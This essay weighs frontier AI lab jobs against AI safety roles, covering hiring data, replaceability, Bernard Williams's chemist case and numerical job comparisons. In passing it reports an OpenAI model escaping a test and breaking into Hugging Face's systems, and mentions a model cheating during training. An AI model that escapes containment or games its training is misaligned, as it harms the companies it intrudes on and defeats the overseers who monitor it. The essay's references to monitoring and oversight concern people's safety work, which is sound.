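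In Clay's preliminary results, about 80% of fellowship alumni were still working in AI safety, and MATS reports a similar figure for its own alumni. That rate will be hard to maintain. Kairos and Constellation put the number of safety researchers at a few thousand, and Kidd cited an estimate that the field grows by about 25% a year. With 4,000 researchers, that growth would create 1,000 jobs a year, in addition to those that open when people leave. If 80% of the 2026 fellows stayed in the field, they would need 1,600 to 2,000 jobs. Unless hiring speeds up, either fewer fellows will find jobs or more of them will go from one fellowship to the next.

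Kairos and Constellation drew on about 30 conversations with senior leaders and on their own hiring experience. They report that an advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a program manager, recruiter or other non-research job may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the basic requirements. They also think the field gains less than it used to from additional researchers, especially those outside the top 10%. The two organisations were announcing a training programme for non-researchers, so they had an interest in this conclusion, but it fits the 80,000 Hours survey, in which leaders also named jobs outside research.

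### What employers advertise

Job advertisements can be used to check the interviews, because employers write them to fill a vacancy rather than to describe the field. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* uses three years of listings, up to March 2026, that 80,000 Hours supplied from its job board. The board gives each job one or more labels for the main skills it requires.

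Across all employers, 43% of the jobs called for research skills and 21% for software engineering. Among the 645 jobs at AI companies, information security was the most common requirement, at 49%, followed by software engineering at 39% and research at 37%. The board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers promising for AI safety or security, so the company figures leave out most ordinary product engineering. They suggest that labs want engineers for safety and security work at least as much as they want researchers. Zurek also found very few programmes that train people in AI security, so a software engineer with security experience may face less competition than one who applies for research jobs.

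These counts show which roles employers want to fill, but not how hard those roles are to fill. If a hundred research openings each drew fifty good applicants, the counts would suggest a huge demand for researchers, even though every opening would be easy to fill. One advertisement may also cover several hires, and many senior jobs are never posted on the board.

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 openings taken directly from the hiring systems of eight safety organisations on June 17, 2026. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, and only 11 advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience. Anthropic's job board, which mostly lists jobs unrelated to safety, had almost the same share of early-career openings. Beginners therefore face much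 the same problem in lab engineering, where agents have taken over some junior work.

### What automation does to demand

AI agents are worsening the shortage of senior people. Employers told MATS Research that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than junior engineers. Experienced engineers notice and correct an agent's bad designs, while less experienced ones often accept code that someone has to rewrite later. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

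Most of the technical organisations in the MATS interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because agents would run more of the experiments and people would have to come up with new directions. But a few weeks later, Kidd thought that Amplifiers would probably be most in demand within a year or two, because the work would depend more on managing people and AI systems. Both forecasts favour people who can direct others' work over people who mainly write code.

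Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, goes further and argues that the field should stop funding people to carry out technical work. On this view, the hard part of alignment research is turning a vague worry into a precise question and judging which questions matter, and AI is unlikely to take over that judgement within 18 months. Shah wanted more implementers, but for a different kind of work. Africa is writing about research projects, where an agent can often run an experiment by itself. Shah's engineers have to change a product that many other teams are also changing, and much of their work is finding out what a change will break and getting it accepted. Agents may write most of the code for both kinds of work, but that would remove less of the job for Shah's engineers.

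Forecasts like these have not been reliable enough to plan a career around. In 2024, almost nobody wanted to hire Connectors, and the people MATS interviewed disagreed about what the field would need later. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable. MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, though one person involved in the later interviews thought the three types were still useful and that the emphasis had shifted. An engineer who spends two years retraining for the type in demand today could finish just as employers start looking for another.

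### How interviews with employers can mislead

Employers know their own vacancies best, but what they say about shortages can be misleading because most of them are recruiting, and the organisations that collect their views often train candidates. Kidd, who runs an organisation himself, acknowledged a conflict of interest when he argued that the field undervalues founders.

A role can also be hard to fill because the salary is too low. Kidd said that frontier labs pay their safety staff as well as anyone else. He believed that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, paid over $300,000 for most roles, while research scientists at another nonprofit, FAR.AI, earned about $100,000 to $170,000, though this may have risen since. If an organisation cannot hire a senior researcher for $150,000 but could for $400,000, it is short of money as much as people, and a donation might do more to fill the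 post than another applicant would.

Employers can report only the needs of organisations that already exist. One commenter on the 2024 interviews compared asking employers how many Connectors they want to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A company with one chief executive doesn't want a second, but the economy might still benefit from more people who can start companies. Demand for Connectors may have been low in 2024 only because Connectors seldom work for somebody else.

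The studies are also not fully independent. Zurek warned that most of the review relied on material from Kidd and MATS, and the field is so small that the same senior people could appear in several sets of interviews. If five reports agree that supervisors are scarce, that is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five separate samples. The job advertisements help because they come from a different source, although Zurek counted those too.

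Employers may overlook people who could do the job. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* reported interviews about non-research roles. One of its readers complained that the field prefers to hire its own members and had not asked more mature industries how they solved similar problems. If the reader is right, some of the shortage comes from how organisations choose people, and an experienced engineer from outside could be what a team needs and still find it hard to get an interview.

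People also disagree about what makes a good safety researcher. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic claimed that the typical MATS participant had got worse as the programme grew, and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had improved. The critic thought these mostly reflected machine-learning skill, which labs reward anyway. Both could be right, which would mean that people who can run experiments are becoming easier to find but people who think well about long-term risk are not.

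None of these studies reports how often or for how long a post stayed empty after the preferred candidate turned it down, which would be the most direct evidence of replaceability. Without it, any estimate of the share of a job's work that each kind of candidate adds beyond what a replacement would do is a matter of judgement.

### How replaceability changes with seniority

The evidence supports rough guesses for four kinds of candidate:

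| Candidate | Share of a job added | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New research contributor straight from a fellowship | 0.1 to 0.3 | The number of supervisors limits the number of posts, and many qualified people apply |
| Research contributor who needs little supervision | 0.5 to 0.8 | Employers with money to spend say they cannot find enough |
| Research lead who can supervise others | 0.8 to 1 | Senior posts stay empty |
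| Senior engineer in an implementation role | 0.5 to 0.9 | The skills are scarce, but labs can move their own engineers |

Some engineers would be harder to replace at a lab than in safety research, the reverse of the usual argument. An experienced systems engineer adds perhaps 0.6 to 0.9 of a job as an ordinary lab engineer. The same person might count as a beginner in safety research, and would then add only 0.1 to 0.3. This does not make the lab job better, since the world may benefit if the lab gets less done. But the engineer cannot assume they would be scarce in research just because some researchers are. They are more likely to be hard to replace in an implementation role or on a research team that needs difficult software.

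A junior applicant can still have an effect when the share is low. They may be much better than the person who would otherwise get the post, even if many people apply. Kidd said there would always be jobs for the best people, and Kairos and Constellation's doubts about extra researchers applied mainly to those outside the top 10%. The displaced candidate may also find useful work elsewhere.

The field also draws its future leads from junior posts, so a newcomer's long-term potential matters as well as their first few years of work. Suppose a typical contributor has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming a lead within five years, and a particular applicant has a 1 in 3 chance. If that applicant takes a post from a typical candidate who then leaves the field, the field gains an expected 0.23 leads, even though the number of junior posts stays the same. If each lead can supervise four contributors, that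 makes room for almost one more contributor on average.

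## When the next candidate would care less about safety

Replaceability can also be a reason to take the lab job. If somebody will build the training infrastructure anyway, it might be better for that person to be an engineer who worries about catastrophe. Philosophers have argued about a similar choice for half a century.

### George the chemist

In *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a young chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George refuses because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man is not keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job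 will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research harder.

A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's well-being, would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. The earlier formula for counterfactual impact must also favour accepting, since the share of a job George adds is zero and his replacement would do more harm than he would.

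Williams objected that utilitarians find this answer obvious because they leave out the idea that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, not for what others do. If George takes the job, developing chemical weapons becomes his own project, whereas if his rival takes it, George has failed to slow the research but has not devoted his working life to something he thinks is wrong. Williams linked this to integrity, meaning roughly that a person's actions fit their deepest commitments.

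He also considered two ways a utilitarian might justify refusing. George might feel terrible about the work, but if accepting is right, a utilitarian has to treat that guilt as irrational and give it little weight. Accepting might also set a bad example, but hardly anyone would hear of George's decision. That second reply is weaker for AI, because many engineers are considering the same few companies and some will follow a colleague they respect.

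Williams accepted that other considerations can sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion case, an army captain will have twenty prisoners shot unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it, but that the decision should not be easy.

### Harms that would happen anyway

Jonathan Glover defended the utilitarian side in 1975. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College course notes on his paper, Glover held that an action is not wrong if it truly makes no difference, but that people claim this far too readily. He imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice losing a single bean, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm,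 equivalent to one person's lunch.

An engineer who brings AI forward by an hour or two is in much the same position as one of the bandits, because a small share of a large harm can still matter. But the bandit example doesn't settle George's case, because his contribution may be large and the older chemist argues that someone else would make it if George didn't.

MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but thinks most people in controversial careers are in a different position, either because they have no deep commitment against the work or because they have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because such jobs usually make climate change worse. But if the job would let her do more to prevent climate change, her deeper commitment to preventing it is a reason to accept. MacAskill's example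 is Friedrich Engels, who supported Karl Marx's research by working at a capitalist firm he hated.

By this reasoning, an engineer who objects to lab work only because it raises the risk of catastrophe should take a lab job that would lower the risk. An engineer who believes nobody should build these systems is more like George. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case for refusing harmful work even if someone else would do it.

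MacAskill also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler did not intend the harm his factories did, and the good he did was enormous. MacAskill accepts that causing a harm is worse than failing to produce an equal benefit, so a small net gain would not have justified running the factories.

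A lab engineer can hardly copy Schindler by working slowly on purpose. That would mean deceiving colleagues, and an engineer who gets little done will have little influence and may lose the job. A conscientious engineer will probably speed the lab up more than the next candidate would have, since the lab judged them the stronger candidate.

A critic on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog objected that MacAskill uses replaceability to set aside the harm a job does. The critic argued that even if everyone who packaged mortgages into securities had given away all they ever earned, they would not have made up for the damage. This argument compares a whole industry's harm with its pay, so it does not show what one banker would have achieved by leaving.

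### How different would the replacement be?

George's choice is simple because Williams stipulates that the rival will certainly take the job if George declines. Suppose an engineer would do 10 units of harm by speeding up AI and 3 units of good by influencing the lab from inside. The replacement would do the same 10 units of harm and no good, and would have no effect on AI without the job. If the lab would certainly hire the replacement, the engineer makes the outcome 3 units better by accepting.

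But an experienced systems engineer probably adds 0.6 to 0.9 of a job. At 0.6, the engineer is responsible for 6 of the 10 units of harm, and the net effect is −3. The job does good overall only if the engineer's influence is worth more than the harm multiplied by the share of a job added. If the displaced candidate would speed up a rival lab just as much, the influence has to be worth more than all 10 units.

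The argument therefore works best for people the lab could easily replace, such as new graduates, but they also tend to have the least influence.

The argument also assumes that the next candidate would care less about safety, which may not be true. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI research. Signing carries little risk, especially when senior managers have signed too, but the number suggests that many of the engineers who might otherwise get the job are worried as well.

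In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, has written that concern rises with seniority at AI companies. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, had also worked at OpenAI. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but people at OpenAI had not really taken them in. If he is right, a worried engineer who takes a job at OpenAI would differ more from the next candidate than one who takes a job at Anthropic. But colleagues who do not share the engineer's worry may also be harder to persuade.

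### What employees have changed

80,000 Hours suggests that employees can push a company to act more ethically by complaining internally, reporting wrongdoing or resigning, especially if the company is small. It adds that this will often make no difference and could backfire, so hoping to change a lab's culture shouldn't be a main reason for joining. Events since 2024 mostly support this advice.

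Several safety staff left OpenAI in spring 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had resigned because he had lost confidence in the company, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, who led its alignment work, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team, which Leike had led with Ilya Sutskever and which had been promised 20% of the company's computing power. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI might have closed both teams anyway, but a safety leader who resigns may draw attention to a problem and leave fewer people working on it.

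Later departures also brought publicity. In January 2025, after leaving OpenAI, Steven Adler called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, 2025). Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week in February 2026, some of them with public warnings. The next month, Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned over its partnership with the US Department of Defense, which OpenAI had already announced (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026).

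Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years on pre-training research, not safety. He accused both his employers of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, although he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Marks and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed parts of his warning. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of Coxon's posts within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had received.

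*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon resigned, which grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. According to paddo, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but published a plan to keep building. Coxon's case shows that a capabilities researcher can reach a huge audience by leaving, and his departure took no one from a safety team. But his case is extreme, and the next engineer to resign will probably get less attention, so the hope of similar publicity is a poor reason to take a lab job.

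OpenAI used to give departing staff financial incentives to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or even mentioning the agreements. The practice was exposed in 2024, and the public outcry led OpenAI to abandon it. This is the clearest success of the period, probably because OpenAI could meet the demand quickly and without giving up much. A lab would have to give up much more to slow down.

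The joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out a few days after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report. Meta's chief scientist signed it too, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the approach. Amodei also signed, so Anthropic's support may reflect what its leaders already thought. Nolan says mounting concern was part of why OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated such incidents. On August 28, however, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

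An engineer's influence over a large decision could easily outweigh their direct effect on the pace of AI. By the earlier estimates, Anthropic's training delay gained two to three days, while one engineer's work speeds up AI by 5 to 8 minutes a year. Someone who made such a delay one percentage point more likely would offset the effect of roughly five to seven years of their own work. But an ordinary engineer probably has far less influence than that. If Anthropic's 5,300 employees shared the credit for the delay equally, each would get about 40 seconds.

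**Raising objections and working with outsiders.** In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni said OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Jamaica Observer, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

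Researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They write that Korbak was the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni was seeking commitments across companies to keep models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. The letter says that Korbak and Balesni both believed they were following the company's norms when dealing with outsiders. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

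Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right, but the researchers had achieved a good deal inside OpenAI. They had helped with an outside investigation of a serious incident, and Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular. The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, the three dismissals could keep many more people quiet, whatever the reason for them.

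**Helping a safety team** gets less publicity and may suit an ordinary engineer better. Someone who monitors training runs may be the first to see a model cheating and can report it. At Google DeepMind, sympathetic product engineers could make it much easier for Shah's team to get a safety measure into Gemini. But colleagues would have provided some of that help anyway, and the engineer spends most of the week speeding up the lab's work.

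### Ten people inside a careless company

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that about ten people who worry about the risks could make a difference even inside a company that is careless about them. They could add monitoring that takes few resources, investigate suspicious behaviour and make sure managers hear about it, though they could not force the company to stop training a dangerous model. If nobody else at the company would do these things, the tenth person adds far more than another safety researcher would at a lab that already has a hundred.

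An ordinary lab engineer would not automatically be one of the ten people Shlegeris has in mind. They would need time for safety work, access to the most capable models, and enough trust from managers to get changes accepted. A Platform Systems engineer at OpenAI may have some of that access, but their job is to keep training fast. To count, they would need a manager who set aside part of their week for safety, or a safety team that could call on them in a crisis. Otherwise, however worried they are, they are among the thousands on the inside who do not do the safety work Shlegeris describes.

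A careless company may also be quick to fire people who cause trouble. If it fired three of the ten, as OpenAI fired three of its safety staff, the group would lose nearly a third of its members. An engineer who is good at the ordinary job and picks objections carefully would probably last longer, but might get used to keeping quiet.

### How the job can change the engineer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced these questions in 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic decide what character and values its Claude models should have. He published his reasons for taking the job and the arguments against it. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He did not think the company's overall effect settled whether to work there, because a particular job can do good at a company that does harm overall.

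He also acknowledged that someone who joins an organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it already does. His own job might be an exception because he works directly on how the models behave, but the rule fits an infrastructure engineer's job much better.

Carlsmith worried that his views would drift towards his colleagues', and people 80,000 Hours consulted gave the same warning. A complete reversal is unlikely at companies that take the risks at least somewhat seriously, but people can gradually come to worry less without hearing a good argument for it. Carlsmith had already published his main views and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic. He would not rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. An engineer with no written record of their views would find it harder to notice them changing.

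Money can make it harder to leave. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should because their pay often rewards staying, at least in the first few years. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before they receive their equity. Coxon left after four months and gave up his equity, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Longer-serving Anthropic staff could lose much more by leaving before they can sell theirs.

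Equity can also affect decisions at work, because making the models safer may make the shares less valuable. One reader told Carlsmith that refusing equity was a basic precaution for someone in his position. Carlsmith planned to accept it for now, partly to donate some of it and partly for his family's security. He also planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave. Another commenter thought that having friends all around who believe in the company probably distorts judgement more than shares do. That seems plausible, but it is a reason to guard against both influences.

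Confidentiality limits what employees can tell the public. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he needed approval only to write about his own work there, and could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he was not speaking for it. He said that if this arrangement stopped working, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. A well-known writer can negotiate such terms more easily than an engineer with no public profile. After the dismissals at OpenAI, Korbak and colleagues asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, because people could no longer tell where the limits were.

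Carlsmith's last worry was that his presence would lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should. So he wrote that the kind of AI it builds has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for preventing this. One more engineer lends a company far less credibility than Carlsmith does. But a lab with many employees who worry about AI risk can present itself as the responsible one, and outsiders do not see which employees disagree with its plans.

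AI companies also apply George's reasoning to themselves. Coxon described people at Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect any rival to be less responsible. Carlsmith thinks the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that somebody else would do it anyway, and he would prefer enforceable limits on everyone. If every lab and engineer reasons this way, they can all end up accelerating something most of them would rather slow down. One engineer would not end the race by refusing to join it or by joining with good intentions.

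### Learning at a lab and moving later

Some engineers plan to spend a few years at a lab, learn how frontier models work and then move into safety. The plan has advantages, since labs fill many implementation roles with their own engineers. Its value depends on how many people who intend to move actually do, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Internal hiring shows that some engineers make the switch, but not what proportion of those who planned to switch did so. Coxon left pre-training by resigning. Some members of Paul Christiano's safety team at OpenAI moved to product work.

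Even a modest yearly chance of abandoning the plan adds up. Suppose that each year an engineer has a 20% chance of losing interest, becoming too attached to the pay or missing the opportunity. The chance that they still intend to follow the plan and can do so is 64% after two years and 33% after five. The engineer speeds up AI from the first year but starts the safety work later, if at all. Someone who expects the most dangerous systems within a few years also has less time to use what they learn.

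The safety team that the engineer hopes to join later may not exist by then. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024. Its successor, Mission Alignment, lasted 16 months before OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, according to The Next Web.

The destination also affects how hard the move is. Frontier labs reportedly pay safety staff as well as other staff, so someone who transfers within a lab gives up little. Moving from a $400,000 infrastructure job to a $150,000 nonprofit job cuts pay by more than 60% and may also mean losing equity. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may also be wary of someone with a financial stake in a lab.

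MacAskill suggested that people who fear being corrupted by their colleagues announce their intentions publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or even bind themselves legally to donate. An engineer who plans to move to safety research could likewise tell friends in that field when they intend to do so, and live on what a nonprofit would pay. Before accepting the lab job, they could ask the head of the lab's safety team how many engineers have transferred to the team in the past two years, and speak to one of them. If nobody has, the engineer should judge the infrastructure job by what it would achieve if they never left.

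## Comparing two job offers with numbers

An engineer choosing between a lab and a safety team has to compare hours of acceleration with years of research, which requires a common unit. One option is the safety work-year, a year of full-time work by an average member of the AI safety field. If highly capable AI arrives sooner, everyone in that field has less time to prepare for it, so the harm from acceleration can be measured in the work-years they lose.

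### The price of acceleration

If capable AI arrives earlier by a fraction *t* of a year, a safety field of *M* people loses *t* × *M* years of work. For one year of lab engineering:

- The engineer speeds up the lab by an illustrative 0.0002 of a year, or 0.0001 with a share of a job added of 0.5.
- If the whole frontier moves with the lab and the field has 2,000 people, it loses 0.0001 × 2,000 = 0.2 work-years. In a working year of 250 days, that is 50 days.
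- If only 6% of the effect reaches the frontier, as the forecast for Anthropic's training delay suggested, the field loses 0.012 work-years, or three working days.

The speed-up, the share and the 6% are assumptions, but several people have tried to estimate the size of the field. In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate* put it at around 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, cites a 2025 count of 1,100 but suspects it is too low, because it covered only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Qureshi estimates a few thousand.

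With 3,000 people working on AI safety, a year of lab engineering takes 0.3 work-years (75 working days) from the field if its full effect reaches the frontier, or 0.018 work-years (four and a half days) if 6% does. The figure of 3,000 may be too low, because acceleration removes working time just before dangerous AI arrives, when the field may be larger. If the field grew by 25% a year for three years, it would have about 5,900 people and the loss would nearly double.

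A count of lab staff offers a rough check on the 6%. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that about 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety. If the four companies were a single lab of 11,000, the same formula implies that one more engineer would speed it up by 0.0036%, which is 18% of the effect on a lab of 2,000. The true figure could be higher, because many of the 11,000 are not technical staff, or lower, because rival labs duplicate each other's work.

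### Three jobs, line by line

Suppose the engineer with the infrastructure offer also has an offer for a junior research role on a safety team. The engineer has years of experience with large computing systems but none in safety research. The comparison below uses a field of 3,000 people and assumes that 6% of a lab's speed-up reaches the frontier. It also includes a senior implementation role, in case the engineer can get one. Apart from the size of the field, the inputs are guesses, taken where possible from the middle of the ranges given earlier.

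A beginner in research might produce half a work-year per year, after subtracting the time a supervisor spends on them, while a senior engineer in an implementation role might produce a full work-year. The lab engineer sets the field back by 0.036 work-years before adjusting for replaceability.

Allowing for replaceability, an experienced systems engineer adds about 0.75 of a job at a frontier lab, 0.2 as a junior researcher and 0.7 in an implementation role. Multiplying each role's value by its share gives −0.027, 0.1 and 0.7 work-years, respectively.

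The **quality gap** is how much less productive the runner-up would be than the engineer in the same job. It might be 10% in the lab job and the junior job, and 20% in the implementation role.

The 0.75 covers all frontier labs together, so an engineer displaced from the lab job leaves frontier AI and counts as zero. A displaced junior researcher might still do 0.1 work-years of useful safety work elsewhere. The implementation role displaces one of the lab's own product engineers, who stays on the product team and sets the field back by 0.027 work-years.

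**Spillover.** Both safety jobs speed up AI a fifth as much as lab engineering does.

**Career capital.** A year in any of the three jobs makes the engineer 5% more productive at safety work for the next five years. That is worth 0.25 work-years to someone who spends all five years doing safety work. The lab engineer has a one in three chance of doing so, and someone in a safety job has an 80% chance. But if the engineer had turned down the safety job, somebody else would often have got the training, so we also have to multiply this benefit by the share of a job added.

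The table gives the results in working days for each year in the job.

| | Lab engineer | Junior research contributor | Senior implementation role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work, after the share added | −7 | +25 | +175 |
| Quality gap | 0 | +10 | +15 |
| Displaced candidate | 0 | +20 | −2 |
| Spillover | Counted above | 0 | −1 |
| Career capital | +21 | +10 | +35 |
| **Total** | **+14** | **+65** | **+222** |

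The junior research job beats the lab job by 51 days a year, but only seven of those days come from avoiding acceleration. On these inputs, the engineer should choose research mainly for the good it does. The gap between the two safety jobs is three times the gap between the lab job and the junior job, so it may be worth searching several more months for a safety role that employers struggle to fill.

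### What changes the ranking

| Assumption changed | Lab engineer | Junior research contributor | Senior implementation role |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +14 | +65 | +222 |
| The whole frontier moves with the lab | −95 | +59 | +170 |
| The engineer does the work of ten at the lab | −67 | +65 | +222 |
| The research team has a fixed number of places, and the runner-up is equally good and would otherwise leave the field | +14 | 0 | +222 |
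| Safety work just before dangerous AI arrives is worth ten times as much as work now | +139 | +151 | +507 |
| The same, and the whole frontier moves with the lab | −954 | +95 | −8 |

An equally good runner-up reduces the value of the research job by only ten days. But if the team also has a fixed number of places and the runner-up would otherwise leave the field, the engineer adds nothing by joining, and the lab job is better because of its career capital. If this engineer could do the work of ten people at the lab, the research job would again be better. Someone that productive would probably also do more than one person's work on a safety team.

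The late premium is the extra value of safety work just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers may be able to do far more because they can study models close to the dangerous ones and have AI do much of the work. A tenfold premium makes acceleration ten times as harmful, because it takes time from that period. It also makes career capital ten times as valuable if the engineer is doing safety work by then. When only 6% of the speed-up reaches the frontier, the two effects bring the lab job almost level with junior research. If all of it does, the lab job does enormous harm, and even the implementation role does slightly more harm than good, because of its spillover and the product engineer who stays in product work.

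The table may undervalue career capital, because labs fill many implementation roles with their own engineers. Suppose two years at the lab would raise the engineer's chance of getting such a role by 30 percentage points compared with two years of research, and the engineer would keep the role for four years. The role is worth 157 more days a year than the junior job, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 4 × 157, or about 188 days. Spread over the two years at the lab, that is 94 days a year, enough to put the lab job ahead. This career capital adds little for someone who expects dangerous AI within three years.

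Donations could have a similar effect. If a year of safety work costs an employer $250,000, an engineer who donates $100,000 a year pays for 100 working days. But many safety employers say they lack good candidates more than money. If the donation adds only half as much work, the lab job and the junior job are about equal.

The comparison also assumes that the engineer has both offers. They might instead have to turn down the lab before knowing whether they will find a research job. If they would do nothing useful if they didn't find one, the search is worth it only if their chance of success is above about one in five (14 ÷ 65).

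Finally, rare events are easy to miss in averages. One of the anonymous experts 80,000 Hours consulted considered an engineer whose sudden insight brings powerful AI forward by six months. A field of 3,000 people would then lose 1,500 work-years. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of this each year is an expected loss of 0.15 work-years, or about 38 days, more than five times the ordinary acceleration in the table. The expert pointed out that the engineer could choose not to tell their employer about the idea.

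### Is a month of time worth a month of work?

The comparison treats losing a month before powerful AI arrives as exactly as bad as losing a month of the safety field's work. Another expert said their advice would probably change if they thought advancing capabilities by a month did much more harm than advancing alignment research by a month did good.

An estimate in work-years might understate the harm of speeding up AI, because some problems take a certain number of years however many people work on them. A third expert imagined a problem that takes 20 years to solve without powerful AI to study and ten years with it, in a world that would survive for only five years after someone built such AI. Researchers would need to have done half of the work before the AI was built. If they are already behind, hiring more of them cannot make up for lost years, and the estimate is far too low.

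Governments and companies need time as well. The 1,386 employees who have so far signed *Pacing the Frontier* want the option of more time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Qureshi notes that the Paris climate agreement came around 50 years after the first scientific warnings about global warming. Suppose an extra year would reduce the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points, with only one of those points coming from the safety field's research. Acceleration would then do four times as much harm as the loss of that research alone, and the lab engineer's seven days would become 28. That would cancel out the lab job's career capital but leave the ranking unchanged.

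Other considerations suggest that this estimate of the loss is too high. The last month of work by 3,000 people may achieve less than an average month, because they will already have done the most useful things they could think of. Acceleration may also ruin a slow project but hardly affect a quick one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that building a safety community in China is more valuable if powerful AI is a long way off, while detailed plans for using existing techniques are most valuable if it is close.

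A modest benefit can outweigh an acceleration of seven days a year. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* argues that people who withdraw from useful work for fear of speeding up AI nearly always do more harm than good. The table supports this argument for work with real safety benefits, such as the implementation role. It supports the argument much less for ordinary lab engineering, where the only benefit is career capital that the engineer may never use.

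Policy could save far more safety research time than one engineer's job choice. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with the previous model. Gould and Bostock consider this disappointing, since Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But for a safety field of 3,000 people, 126 days is over 1,000 work-years. If each engineer who turns down a year at a lab saves 0.027 work-years, more than 38,000 would have to do so to save as much.

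### Could acceleration do good?

All of this assumes that getting powerful AI sooner is bad. One argument against that assumption is the risk of a hardware overhang. As 80,000 Hours explains, the world's supply of chips may keep growing even if AI research slows down. Researchers who later found better methods could apply them to a huge stock of hardware at once, and AI might go from manageable to dangerous very quickly. Faster progress now would use up some of that stock and give safety researchers more time with models that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do serious harm.

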